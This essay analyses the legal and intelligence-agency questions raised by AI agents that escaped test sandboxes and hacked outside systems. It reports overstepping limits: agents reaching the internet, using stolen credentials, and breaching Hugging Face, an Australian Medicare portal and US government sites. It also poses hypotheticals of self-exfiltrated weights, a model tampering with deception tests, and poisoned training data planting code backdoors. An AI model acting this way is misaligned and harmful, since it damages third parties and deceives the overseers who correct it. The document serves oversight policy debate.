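In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had relaxed their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose only link to the outside ran through another company's software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that the models found a flaw in that software on July 9 and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days. They used stolen credentials and were looking for information that would help them finish their task, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Hugging Face had already called law enforcement when OpenAI explained, a few days later, that the intruders were its own models,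 Above the Law reports.

The news led Anthropic to review its own test records. It found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. In September the company judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes three more targets, all parts of the US government.

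The breach of an Australian Medicare website is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence:

- On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent, without the safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then hacked a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.
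- By August 12 OpenAI's security team had found the breach while going back over billions of test and training runs.
- On September 10 OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- On September 15 the agency's security team confirmed that the flaw was real.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

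The agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of some program files and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other Australian government systems may also have been compromised.

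The developers and their victims did most of the investigating. Australia's government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a congressional inquiry, but as of September 24 the FBI had not announced any investigation, Tucker reported. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have led an inquiry into any of these incidents.

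### Why an internal fault is not an intelligence matter

Foreign intelligence and counterintelligence must both involve a foreign link or international terrorism. The Hugging Face break-in involved neither, since both companies were American and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test because of how OpenAI had trained them and set up the sandbox. An NSA analyst who investigated those causes would be examining an American company's domestic activities.

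The Medicare breach had a foreign victim, but that made only part of it a subject for foreign intelligence. Read literally, the White House order would treat a report on the Australian portal's defenses as foreign intelligence, because it concerns a foreign government's capabilities. A report on the agent's behavior would not qualify, because the agent was an American company's software doing an American company's research, and no foreigner had sent it. For the same reason, the breach was not a counterintelligence matter.

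The result would be different for a foreign developer. The NSA could collect information about whether a DeepSeek model deceives its makers, because a foreign organization's capabilities are a subject of foreign intelligence. Australia's signals intelligence agency could in principle collect the same information about OpenAI's models, since its statute covers organizations outside Australia. The NSA therefore has a clearer mission to look for misalignment at foreign developers than at American ones. That distinction makes sense as a way to protect Americans from spying, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

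An agency that wants a role at an American lab has five possible routes: a foreign link, a hacking test that also reveals bad behavior, a loan of experts, a criminal investigation or a new assignment.

### A foreign link

If a foreign service planted the bad behavior, or a foreign buyer obtained the misaligned model, the ordinary definitions apply. The FBI can open a preliminary investigation on an allegation alone, so a lab that found suspicious material in its training data could ask for help before knowing who put it there.

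This route covers only the foreign part of a problem, and investigators may not know for months whether a foreign part exists. It is also easy to abuse. Every large lab has foreign employees and customers and trains on text from foreign websites, so an official who wanted to watch a lab could nearly always suggest some foreign link. Operation CHAOS kept growing although the CIA found no significant foreign influence on protesters, and an agency could spend just as long searching trillions of words of training data for Chinese tampering.

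### Hacking tests that reveal bad behavior

NSA staff who test models under the June 2026 order would sometimes learn about more than a model's hacking ability. A model told to attack one computer might also attack neighboring computers or erase the record of what it had done. OpenAI's models escaped during this kind of test. The developer's consent would normally let the NSA keep what it learned about the company's model.

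This route is weak because the NSA only has to produce a score. A tester could record that a model had broken out of its sandbox and simply give it a high score. The order does not require the NSA to investigate why the model did it or to tell CAISI. The developer might also have negotiated terms that forbid any use of the model beyond the hacking test. The order would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent was an internal one.

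An NSA test could also go wrong in the way the companies' tests did. If a model escaped from the agency's sandbox and copied files from an American company, the NSA would hold information it had no authority to collect, even though nobody there had meant to collect it. Agency heads must report to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small panel that advises the president, any activities they have reason to believe may be unlawful. It is unclear whether the ban on NSA searches inside the country covers a search by an escaped model.

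### Experts on loan

Lending NSA specialists to CAISI under the expert-assistance clause of Executive Order 12333 is the legally safest option because it does not require a foreign link. But it depends entirely on CAISI. The specialists get no more access than CAISI has, and if the White House told CAISI to stop testing, they would have nothing to help with.

Loaned NSA staff would be most useful where misbehavior involves hacking. They could reconstruct how an agent escaped a sandbox and which records it altered. They would have less of an advantage in explaining why training had produced a model that tried to escape, because AI researchers outside the agencies have studied that question more.

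### Criminal investigation of an act nobody intended

The FBI can investigate an American lab without any foreign link if someone there may have committed a federal crime. A person who did what OpenAI's models did would very probably face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, made this point to a Senate hearing on September 30, according to Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Ohm said the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession included if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

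But no employee told the models to break in, and the offenses in the Act depend on what a person knew or intended. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it now stands. A company can commit a crime through an employee who acts on its behalf, but the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says OpenAI would have been liable if one of its staff had done the same.

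Cohen and her colleagues see a possible way around this in a clause of the Act that punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that removing the safeguards from a skilled hacking model and leaving it any connection to the internet could be reckless. That may well be reckless in the everyday sense, but in this clause recklessness applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still need to show that OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face's computers.

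The precedent they cite has the same limit. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many more machines than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Morris had written the program to get into computers he had no permission to use, though he had not intended the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, had told its models to hack inside a sandbox. The Morris case would be a closer match for a developer that deliberately sent an agent into outside systems and then lost control of it.

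Repeated incidents may make a prosecution easier. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known its models might do this. He thinks that after three or four incidents, another one is at least "knowing". A company that ran the same test again with the same faulty sandbox would find it hard to claim surprise. But a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular one will, and a company that had repaired the sandbox would have a good defense.

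Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the customer who gives the agent its task is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling protects developers whose customers misuse an agent. In a developer's own tests there is no customer, so a prosecutor could argue that the developer is the user, but would still have to prove intent.

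The FBI does not seem eager to try. Tucker reports that its director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who build models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But even a willing prosecutor would need a break-in or some other crime, so the FBI would have nothing to investigate if a model deceived only its own developer.

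Victims can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended harm. Hugging Face has said it will not take legal action. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI is already being sued over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. A lawsuit could force a developer to hand over internal records, something no intelligence agency can do in a purely domestic case.

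### A new assignment from the president or Congress

The president could tell the NSA to watch for misaligned AI at American developers, either under the clause on further duties in Executive Order 12333 or by amending that order. The NSA would still need each developer's consent, and the next president could cancel the assignment.

The order also lets the president designate new members of the intelligence community. He could designate CAISI, for example, which might help it get classified information. This would also put CAISI under the intelligence agencies' rules on information about US persons. Developers who were comfortable with CAISI as a standards body might be less comfortable with it as part of the intelligence community.

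Congress could do much more, because it can require developers to cooperate. Its main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The government has more freedom to inspect a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI development is not one of them, at least until Congress regulates it much more heavily. A law that made developers hand over models would be more likely to survive a Fourth Amendment challenge if it let them ask a judge to review the demand first.

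### What the Warner bill and its rivals would allow

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require a developer to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days after a warning to provide access and withdraw the model. If it still did not comply, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

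A new board inside NIST would work out which abilities make a model dangerous enough to meet the definition. The NSA, NIST, CISA, the Treasury and the Secretary of Commerce would each choose at least one member, and the board would also include outside experts. This would give the NSA less control over the definition than it has under the June order.

The NSA could not block a release or make the developer fix anything. It would send guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill does not explain what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, or how to settle a disagreement about the results. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

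The bill was not written to address misalignment. The word "alignment" appears once, in a definition of security weaknesses that includes attacks on a system's "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms". That describes an outsider damaging a model's alignment, not a model that was misaligned to begin with. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear. The NSA's guidance would cover threats to the model's security and the ways foreign actors might use the model. Office of Mark Warner (2026) likewise describes the bill as protection against "foreign adversaries and malicious actors".

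Two of its provisions could still help. One would have NIST run a public database of AI incidents, based partly on voluntary reports. A "safety incident" would include any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, even if no foreigner or attacker was involved. The other would require the NSA to open a secure test facility to companies, other agencies and qualified independent researchers. The NSA could restrict the researchers' publications only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. Someone studying deception in an unreleased model might get better access there than anywhere else outside the company.

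The bill has a serious gap, because the duty to provide access begins only when a developer is about to put a model on the market, and the Medicare agent was internal. The bill also says that its section on sharing intelligence with companies authorizes no new collection on US persons, but that assurance does not cover the section on access to models. Congress could add a rule about what the NSA may do with a model's weights after testing them.

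Other proposals give intelligence agencies a smaller role. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the means to do this and report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, an article on the website of Lieu's office. The test would be whether a system could cause catastrophic harm, apparently regardless of who or what was behind it.

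Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to change the hacking law instead. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. This standard would largely solve the problem of intent and give the FBI a reason to examine a lab's precautions after a break-in. The bill would not cover a model that misbehaved without hacking anything. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

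Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) have proposed the main civilian alternative. The June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026) opens with provisions on CAISI and on reducing catastrophic risk. The two have since introduced part of it as a bill that would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

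### Four cases

In the first case, a lab discovers that its coding model inserts a hidden weakness whenever it writes software for a particular bank. Researchers trace this to documents on websites that the lab used for training. If a foreign intelligence service planted the documents, this is sabotage and a counterintelligence matter. The FBI would lead the investigation, the NSA could look abroad for the people responsible, and both could warn other labs. The model's behavior would be evidence of what the saboteurs wanted, so the NSA would have good grounds to help study it if the lab agreed. If the documents turned out to be an amateur's bad code, the NSA would lose those grounds and would have to decide which of its files on the lab it could keep.

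In another hypothetical case, an American model copies its own weights to a rented server in Romania. Nobody abroad told it to, so the escape is not a counterintelligence matter. But the NSA could try to find out whether a foreign government or criminal group had obtained the copy, because that would be foreign intelligence. The lab would presumably be glad to let the agency examine its weights. The lab could ask the hosting company to delete the copy, or the FBI could ask the Romanian police to have it deleted. These requests might be too slow if the model kept moving between countries, and a secret American operation to delete it would need separate legal authority. Finding out why the model copied itself would still mean investigating the American lab.

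At a third lab, a model helping with safety research quietly changes the code for tests meant to detect deception, so the results look better than they should. This may be the most worrying of the four cases, because it could hide other faults, yet it gives intelligence agencies the least to do. No foreigner is involved, the model had permission to use the computers, and the hacking law does not punish software. The NSA would have its own reason to investigate only if the government used the model or was considering buying it. Otherwise the lab, its auditors or CAISI would investigate, perhaps with borrowed NSA staff. They would have to check the results without relying on the same model.

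In the final case, the lab's executives learn of the sabotage and hide it. Criminal law is much more useful here because people chose to conceal what happened. Lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime, and so is destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. An executive who gave CAISI false test results could go to prison, and misleading investors could be fraud. NSA staff could not go looking for evidence of such a crime, but if they came across it while testing another of the lab's models, they could keep it, and the agency would have to report certain federal crimes to the Attorney General.

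It is harder to punish executives for staying silent than for lying. Ohm told the Senate that the law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or an adversary exploits them. Companies have no general federal duty to report misalignment either. A California law passed in 2025 does require large developers to report some incidents to the state's emergency office. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The executives in this example might be breaking that law just by keeping quiet, but California officials would be the ones to enforce it.

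### Whether the work needs an intelligence agency

The argument for giving the job to intelligence agencies rests on their skill and secrecy. The NSA's hacking expertise is useful for dealing with AI agents that break into other people's computers. The agency can also store model weights where foreign spies would find them hard to reach. Secrecy is particularly valuable in tests for misalignment, because a developer that knows the questions may train its model to pass them without making it safer.

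Much of this argument supports giving the NSA a role, but not control. Civilian testers can keep questions secret too, and it is not obvious that intelligence officers know more than others about why models deceive people. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to 葉, he told senators that within 12 months models might develop a language humans cannot understand, and that there is no reliable way to monitor such systems. If the experts are this unsure, it seems unwise to put the research where few of them can read it.

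The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests a compromise. It objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Under its proposal, federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess models independently, while cleared agencies kept the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and AI developers do not pay them. The proposal is about hacking, but the same centers could test for misalignment if the government asked them to. They would be less independent of the Pentagon, which funds many of them, than of AI developers.

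Private auditors have the opposite problem, since the developer usually chooses and pays them. Their one large advantage is that they can work inside the company all year and look at models it never releases. Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, King & Spalding reports. Such a body could choose the auditors, making them harder for a developer to influence.

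Auditors and civilian testers seem better placed than intelligence agencies to do the routine work, provided that the law gives them access to internal models and some protection from the companies they examine. Federal law does not yet provide either. But if a model escaped to a foreign network, the NSA could lawfully intercept the traffic to find out who was running it, which no auditor could do.
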